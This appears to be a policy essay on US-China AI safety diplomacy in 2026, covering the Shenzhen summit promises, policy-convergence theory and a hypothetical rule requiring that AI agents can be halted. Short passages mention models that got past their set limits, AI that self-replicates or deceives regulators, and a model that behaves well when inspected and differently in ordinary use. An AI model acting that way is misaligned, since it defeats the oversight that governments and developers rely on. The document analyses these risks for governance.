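Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By the next day Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not list them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a broader agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

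Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. He told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

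The first promise would bar a drone from choosing its own target. The second would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to thousands of autonomous drones, because a human had launched the operation. Humans already give the order for major military operations, so the second promise would restrict neither side much.

A promise to keep a human in every military decision would be a large change for the United States. If Trump had made it to Xi, he would have conceded to China much of what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic in their dispute over autonomous weapons. It is therefore more plausible that the leaders agreed to the narrower promise.

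In February 2026, 35 countries signed a written declaration on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons at a conference on military AI in Spain, but the United States and China did not. A spoken understanding between presidents may still influence how their officers plan, but it is easier to deny than a written one, and the two sides can remember it differently.

### Whether each government contradicts itself

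On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Four days earlier, his Treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public statements and its private diplomacy don't fully match.

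Trump's and Bessent's positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a channel between governments does not make any company slow down or ask for permission. Trump could therefore want one while opposing new rules for developers. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar distinction after the summit. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote that the United States is committed to dialogue on superintelligence but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

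Some of Bessent's other remarks are harder to fit with Trump's. When Brown's colleague at Axios asked Bessent about AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he thought it would help China catch up. Although Bessent was leaving the decision to companies and Trump was arguing about national policy, a company that took Bessent's advice would, by Trump's reasoning, help China catch up.

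Bessent also complains that Chinese open models are nearly as powerful as American ones and come "without guardrails", yet he wants American companies to develop more open models to compete with them. That would increase the number of models available to terrorists.

China's statements look inconsistent in a different way. In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The state-run Global Times called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", and the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in Washington, Xi called for human control of AI.

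But Amodei had also argued that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips, and the Global Times objected that his essay was "packed with containment provisions". It is consistent to want AI to stay under human control and to reject a plan that would keep one's own country behind.

Even an equal slowdown would be unattractive to Beijing, since it would preserve the American lead. Washington has reason to reject a slowdown it can't verify, because China might secretly use the time to catch up. Both governments can therefore sincerely fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down. Trump was right that China shared his opposition to a slowdown. If he also meant that Beijing wanted to leave AI unregulated, he was wrong, since China tests chatbots before their release and regulates companies much more closely than Washington does.

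Bessent thinks Chinese officials have recently become more worried about their own models. He cites a case in which Moonshot AI's Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and says the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". Bessent is an American negotiator describing the other side's views, and his account suits his argument that open Chinese models are the problem. But it is plausible, because a leak of Chinese data to an American company would alarm Beijing regardless of its views on extinction.

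### What the promises are worth

The two governments have agreed to exchange views in the dialogue and to set up a way to communicate through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had expected the September talks to seek agreement on basic terms at most, such as a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xinhua's list of results doesn't include any agreement on such terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

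The promises are also hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn the first into the second. Neither country is likely to let the other examine its weapons software. The incident channel is a little easier to check, because victims and researchers sometimes expose incidents that a government kept quiet. If China learned from a newspaper that an American model had attacked a Chinese hospital, it would know that Washington had either missed the attack or failed to send a notice.

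Keeping these promises has so far required little of either side. Greer excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment from the New York talks, although reopening them has been Beijing's most consistent aim. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the new restrictions as one of the tests of the two countries' détente. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

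The protocol that Bessent described in May would require greater concessions, mainly from China. China could honour it fully only if its companies stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, a practice that helps them win users abroad. The United States, which has the lead, would give up more than China in an agreement to slow development or to relax chip controls.

Specialists disagree about whether Washington should loosen its chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it should consider doing so. Triolo warns that tighter restrictions will make technical talks on safety harder. The objection to Mallaby's trade is that the United States could not easily check whether China was keeping its side of the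 pact, even though the chips could be seen arriving in China. Triolo's warning has not yet come true, since Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the new restrictions. That may only be because the talks have required too little of Beijing for it to gain much by walking out.

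## Why the concerns overlap, and whether shared reasons are needed

American and Chinese officials published nearly identical sentences about AI after their September 2026 summit because they had negotiated the wording. Most similarities between national AI rules are harder to explain.

Bennett's *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* names four causes of policy convergence. In emulation, a government copies another's programme. In elite networking, officials and experts from different countries meet and come to see a problem the same way. In harmonisation, governments adopt common rules through an international institution. In penetration, outsiders such as multinational companies push a government to conform.

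Later researchers study policy diffusion, the influence of one government's policies on another's. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) distinguish learning, in which governments respond to a policy's success or failure elsewhere, from emulation, in which they adopt a policy because it seems proper. They also include competition between governments for resources. *Transnational diffusion* adds coercion, which resembles Bennett's penetration.

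Governments may also arrive at similar rules without contact. Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, compare this to people who all open their umbrellas when it rains, and quote Bennett's warning against assuming that similar policies must have an international cause. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists in which governments record their own AI systems, makes the same point. Showing that a policy spread in a particular way requires evidence of a link, such as a borrowed template or membership of the same professional network.

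Rivalry could also explain the overlap, since a government may talk about AI safety to embarrass a competitor or to look responsible. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem at home | Soon after the harm appears there | Each country's own legal terms | Serious, because people want the harm to stop |
| Emulation | In a wave after a prominent first mover | Borrowed phrases and numbers | Often weak, because having the rule is much of the point |
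| Elite networking | After experts meet or publish, sometimes before any harm | Shared technical terms | Mostly guidance, because experts can't compel anyone |
| Harmonisation | On dates in a treaty or common law | Nearly identical | By a common court or institution |
| Markets and outside pressure | When a large market or key supplier changes its terms | Close to the stronger party's | As strict as the pressure, or looser if countries compete for business |
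| Rivalry and reputation | Around summits and a rival's failures | Written for foreigners, often critical of the rival | Little at home |

### The same problem at home

Companion chatbots fit the umbrella explanation best. Italy's data protection authority did not need a foreign model to see that Replika was sending sexual messages to children. It acted against the app a year before Sewell Setzer's death in Florida, relied on existing European data law and later imposed a fine, as the explanation predicts.

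The later laws look less independent. New York and California both require a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Lawmakers in two states could easily think of a reminder independently, but nothing known about teenagers makes three hours the right interval, and China chose two. One state probably took the number from the other, or both took it from a common draft.

Holzinger and Knill count political demand as part of this explanation, as when green parties in several countries press for similar environmental laws. For AI, public worry only partly matches how strict a country's rules are. In 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The EU's strict law and India's voluntary guidelines fit a link between worry and strict rules. But South Korea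 has a comprehensive AI law and China has had binding rules since 2022, while the US Congress has passed no comprehensive statute even though the American public is more nervous.

The survey is a rough test because a person can be excited and nervous at once, and because Ipsos recruits largely online, which leaves out many people in poorer countries. Strict rules may also make people less nervous, so the public mood could be a result of the rules rather than a cause. Even so, regional differences in mood don't explain much of the difference between national rules. Public opinion probably matters more for particular harms. Parents who had lost children helped to pass California's chatbot laws, but when the first rules on loss of control appeared, no comparable group of victims had asked governments to prevent it.

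### Copying a number

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is a good sign that lawmakers copied one another. President Biden's order used it in October 2023, and California and South Korea later chose the same number. No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶. Regulating a product by the amount of computation used to make it is also unusual enough to suggest copying, although the matching numbers could be a coincidence, since a lawmaker who wants a round power of ten has few to choose from.

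Uncertainty makes this kind of copying more likely. Holzinger and Knill report that organisations imitate one another most when an innovation is poorly understood, and that governments in a hurry copy without much analysis. Both conditions applied to AI in 2023. South Korea's light penalties also fit the prediction of weak enforcement, but California's much larger ones don't.

National AI strategies show emulation on a larger scale. Canada published the first in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Of the 74 strategies they analysed, 71 support AI research and 68 call for ethical use, but the strategies differ on human rights goals and on whether the public should take part in making policy. Supporting research and ethics commits a government to very little, so governments could be endorsing both because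 they want to look modern.

Holzinger and Knill expect governments to converge most on having a policy at all, less on their choice of tools and least on the exact settings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of 24 countries published in November by the China-based World Internet Conference, fits this pattern. It used public information to judge how ready each country was to deal with risks from frontier models. Most had policies and had set up institutions, which is easier to copy than training people to test models. They were weaker on evaluating models and on verifying that companies comply, and fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

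Stone (2004) argues in *Transfer Agents and Global Networks in the 'Transnationalisation' of Policy* that some officials adopt foreign lessons for symbolic purposes or to win political support, without changing their minds, which could also explain such gaps. She describes a Canadian aid project in Ukraine whose local partners reported on women's participation because the donor required it, though many of them denied that there was a problem. A government could likewise set up an AI safety institute without sharing the concerns behind it.

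### Scientists who meet across borders

Expert networks explain the shared concern about loss of control better than domestic pressure does. When TC260 published its first framework in September 2024, no public incident had forced any government to deal with an AI that copied itself or sought power, but scientists had been discussing both. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In March 2024, six months before the framework, the scientists issued a statement in Beijing proposing "red lines" against AI that replicates by itself or deceives regulators.

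The same people also advised Western officials. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the dialogues, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. This is the kind of link between adopters required in the study of AI registers. It doesn't prove that the dialogues shaped TC260's scenarios, because TC260 has not published where the scenarios came from, and its drafters could have read the same research without attending any meeting.

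Governments have since built more formal channels for the evidence. The leaders who met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a regular scientific assessment, and its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It drew on more than 100 experts and on an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, although American academics still helped to write it and American companies reviewed it.

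The International AI Safety Report covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Like TC260's third framework, it warns that safety tests are becoming less reliable. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same evidence. The report can therefore help explain why officials in different countries describe a danger in similar terms, but not why they choose to require licences or impose fines.

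Shared evidence about what AI can do does not determine what a government should want from it. Two ministers who wrote forewords to the report drew different lessons from it. Kanishka Narayan of Britain wrote about trust, adoption and the work of his country's AI Security Institute, while Ashwini Vaishnaw of India tied safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

Singapore runs the other main channel, an annual meeting at which scientists agree on research priorities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), more than 100 participants from 11 countries attended the first meeting in April 2025. The second, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. Its steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety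 Research Priorities* (2026) argues that rivals can share much safety research without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aircraft safety. The paper's contributors include staff of the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, and CAICT, the Chinese state-linked institute that tests models. It lists nobody from CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

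These networks are small, and their members also produce much of the evidence that governments agree. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, and Conor McGlynn, one of its core writers, co-wrote the comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues. Scott Singer, who with Matt Sheehan judged China's framework to be mainly domestic, was in the report's writing group. They know the documents unusually well. But people who work to bring the two countries together may also be quicker to see common ground, so the finding of overlap would be firmer if a sceptic reproduced it.

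Expert networks probably put loss of control over AI on governments' agendas, and incidents have kept it there. By 2026 American and Chinese models had already got past the limits set for them, so governments no longer needed scientists' forecasts to be worried.

### Common law, markets and suppliers

French and Polish AI rules are similar almost entirely because of harmonisation, since the AI Act applies directly in both countries with the same text and dates. Harmonisation explains little of the overlap between Chinese and US rules, because the two countries have no common AI law and no court that could enforce one.

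Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) studied why environmental policies converged across 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. They found that harmonisation was the main cause and that communication between countries also contributed considerably, while competition for business seemed to play no part. If AI policy works the same way, the United States and China have to rely on communication to bring their rules closer, because they lack harmonisation, the stronger cause.

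A large market can also spread its rules without a treaty. Wa Nkongolo mentions the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in Europe follow European rules everywhere because it is cheaper. Something similar happened among American states when New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, which spared companies a second set of definitions. According to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), Illinois has also passed a law requiring leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

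The rules against model theft at G42 in Abu Dhabi may be meant partly to reassure its American chip suppliers. They are closer to what Bennett meant by penetration, because the US government can enforce its conditions by stopping chip exports.

Competition might instead weaken rules, if governments fear that developers will leave. The EU's decision to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems fits this prediction, but stricter Californian rules on chatbots for children don't. One reason may be that many AI rules apply to whatever a company sells in a place, wherever its offices are. A developer can't escape the AI Act by moving from Paris to Texas if it still sells to European customers.

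### Safety talk as rivalry

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat Chinese AI diplomacy as a challenge to American power. Some of the timing supports this view. In July 2026, days after the UN's dialogue in Geneva, China gathered 29 governments in Shanghai to found its AI organisation. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (China Economic Net, 2026) lists other announcements from the same week, including an action plan on AI ethics and training pledges. The *Qiushi* website's article also blamed American policy for OpenAI's security incident.

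Rivalry explains China's domestic rules much less well. The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China had already built an extensive system of AI rules before the recent American calls for regulation. China's chatbot tests are expensive for Chinese companies, and most foreigners never see them, so they are a poor way to win admiration abroad.

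Since September, Chinese companies have also taken safety measures that are hard to dismiss as talk. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for extreme risks, and Moonshot has reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest Kimi model. A company that weakens a capability customers want is giving up some of its product's appeal for safety. It may do so to reassure regulators or foreign buyers, but even then its concern for reputation changes what the model can do.

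### Agreement without common reasons

These causes give governments similar worries but rather different motives. Political philosophers and lawyers have long asked whether people in that position can keep to a common rule.

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society of Catholics, Muslims and atheists could be both just and stable. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because nobody has the authority to rule another person's mind.

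Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other on those terms, and either would have suppressed the other if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to the principles even if their own group came to power, because they believe in them.

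By this standard, most of what the United States and China have agreed on about AI is a modus vivendi. Each wants warning of the other's accidents, and neither has said it would owe such a warning to a country too weak to retaliate.

Iason Gabriel applied Rawls's idea to value alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He considered three ways to choose principles for AI fairly when people disagree about morality. One was to find an overlapping consensus, perhaps around human rights. The others were to choose principles without knowing one's own place in society, and to combine people's preferences through something like voting. All three assume that people are free and equal, so they suit an agreement among the world's citizens better than one among its governments, some of which do not accept that citizens may choose who rules them.

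Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi and three colleagues focused more on practical cooperation, arguing in 2020 that much of the mistrust between Western and East Asian countries comes from misunderstanding, and that countries can cooperate on AI without first agreeing on values. Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, and Zeng, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, are now two of the three leaders of the World Internet Conference programme that produced the survey of 24 countries. The programme's report applies the 2020 argument, but it leaves out military AI, where governments' reasons conflict most.

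The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular outcomes, a less ambitious goal than Rawls's consensus on general principles. In what he called an incompletely theorised agreement, people settle what to do and leave the deeper reasons unsaid. Three judges can decide that a tenant wins her case without sharing a theory of property. People can agree to protect a rare species, some because God made it, some because it may yield a medicine and others because a forest depends on it.

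The Bletchley Declaration does almost the reverse, since its signatories agreed on the general idea that AI should be safe but left the particular cases open. Sunstein also recognised this kind of agreement, which is common in constitutions. A constitution can protect "freedom of speech" and leave later judges to decide what the phrase covers, but rival governments have no such judge to decide what counts as safe AI.

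Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that researchers and advocates worried about present harms could support the same policies as those worried about the long-term effects of advanced AI, without settling which worry mattered more. Their solution is harder to use between states, which have armies and may not be able to resume talks as easily as researchers can after falling out over a joint policy.

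### One rule, two opposite reasons

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a rule for AI agents. Before letting an agent act on the internet, a developer must show that a named employee can halt, within one minute, every copy running on computers the developer controls. If a halt fails, the developer must tell its government, which must tell the other government within 24 hours.

Beijing might accept this rule because it would extend the state's control. Officials would know whom to call at each company and would be told when that person could not stop the AI system. Washington might accept it because it would limit the state's control to requiring one test and one report. The president could then say that AI is under control without creating a licence or a regulator with the power to block a product.

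Neither government would have to persuade the other of its reasons. An inspector in Shenzhen or San Francisco would start the agents, order them to halt and time how long they took to stop. In both cities, a halt that took forty seconds would pass and one that took ninety would fail. Thorbecke makes a similar argument about motives. She says the Chinese Communist Party wants nothing to threaten its grip on power, and American companies can't please investors with products too dangerous to release. She thinks appealing to each side's self-interest may achieve more than a grand accord.

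### When such agreements break

One objection is that each government will keep the rule only as long as its own reason lasts. If Congress created a licensing system anyway, the halt rule would no longer protect American companies from one, and the US government might lose interest in the rule. If Chinese officials gained the ability to shut down any model from the data centre, they would have less need for a company employee to do it. Two governments that shared the goal of preventing runaway AI would have a reason to keep the rule in either case.

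Unclear terms also cause trouble, because people usually interpret them by asking what the rule is for, and the two governments would give different answers. The Chinese government might think a Party official could serve as the "named employee". The US government might want the rule to cover copies of a model that strangers have downloaded, which would make it nearly impossible for Chinese developers of open models to comply.

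Guo and Zhang would expect such disputes, but they attribute failures of coordination to the lack of a shared object rather than to disagreement about values. If they are right, shared reasons would not be enough either, because two governments with the same values could still mean different things by "incident" and would need a better definition.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, supports both the objection and the reply. One passage dealt loosely with future systems based on "other physical principles", and in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would have let it test such systems in space. The administration argued over this for years with both the Soviet Union and the Senate. In 2002 the United States left the treaty because it had come to worry more about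 missiles from smaller states.

Another, much narrower clause allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government at first denied that it broke the treaty, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The two sides had no common political philosophy to appeal to, but satellite photographs could show whether a radar's location broke the clause.

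Narrow wording can do the same for AI in some cases. The phrase "computers the developer controls" excludes downloaded copies from the halt rule, and "one minute" prevents argument about what counts as prompt. Verification is harder, because satellites can't show whether an agent has stopped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research on mechanisms built into chips that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets. These mechanisms are still a research priority, so negotiators can't yet count on them.

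Another problem is that an AI model, unlike a radar, might recognise an inspection and halt when ordered, but behave differently in ordinary use. Inspectors would have to order some halts without warning during ordinary use, and companies would object to the interruptions.

A narrowly worded rule covers less. The halt rule would do nothing about a model that thieves had stolen or that its developer had published. The two governments would need a second agreement to deal with published models, and careful drafting alone would not persuade Beijing to give up the benefits of open release.
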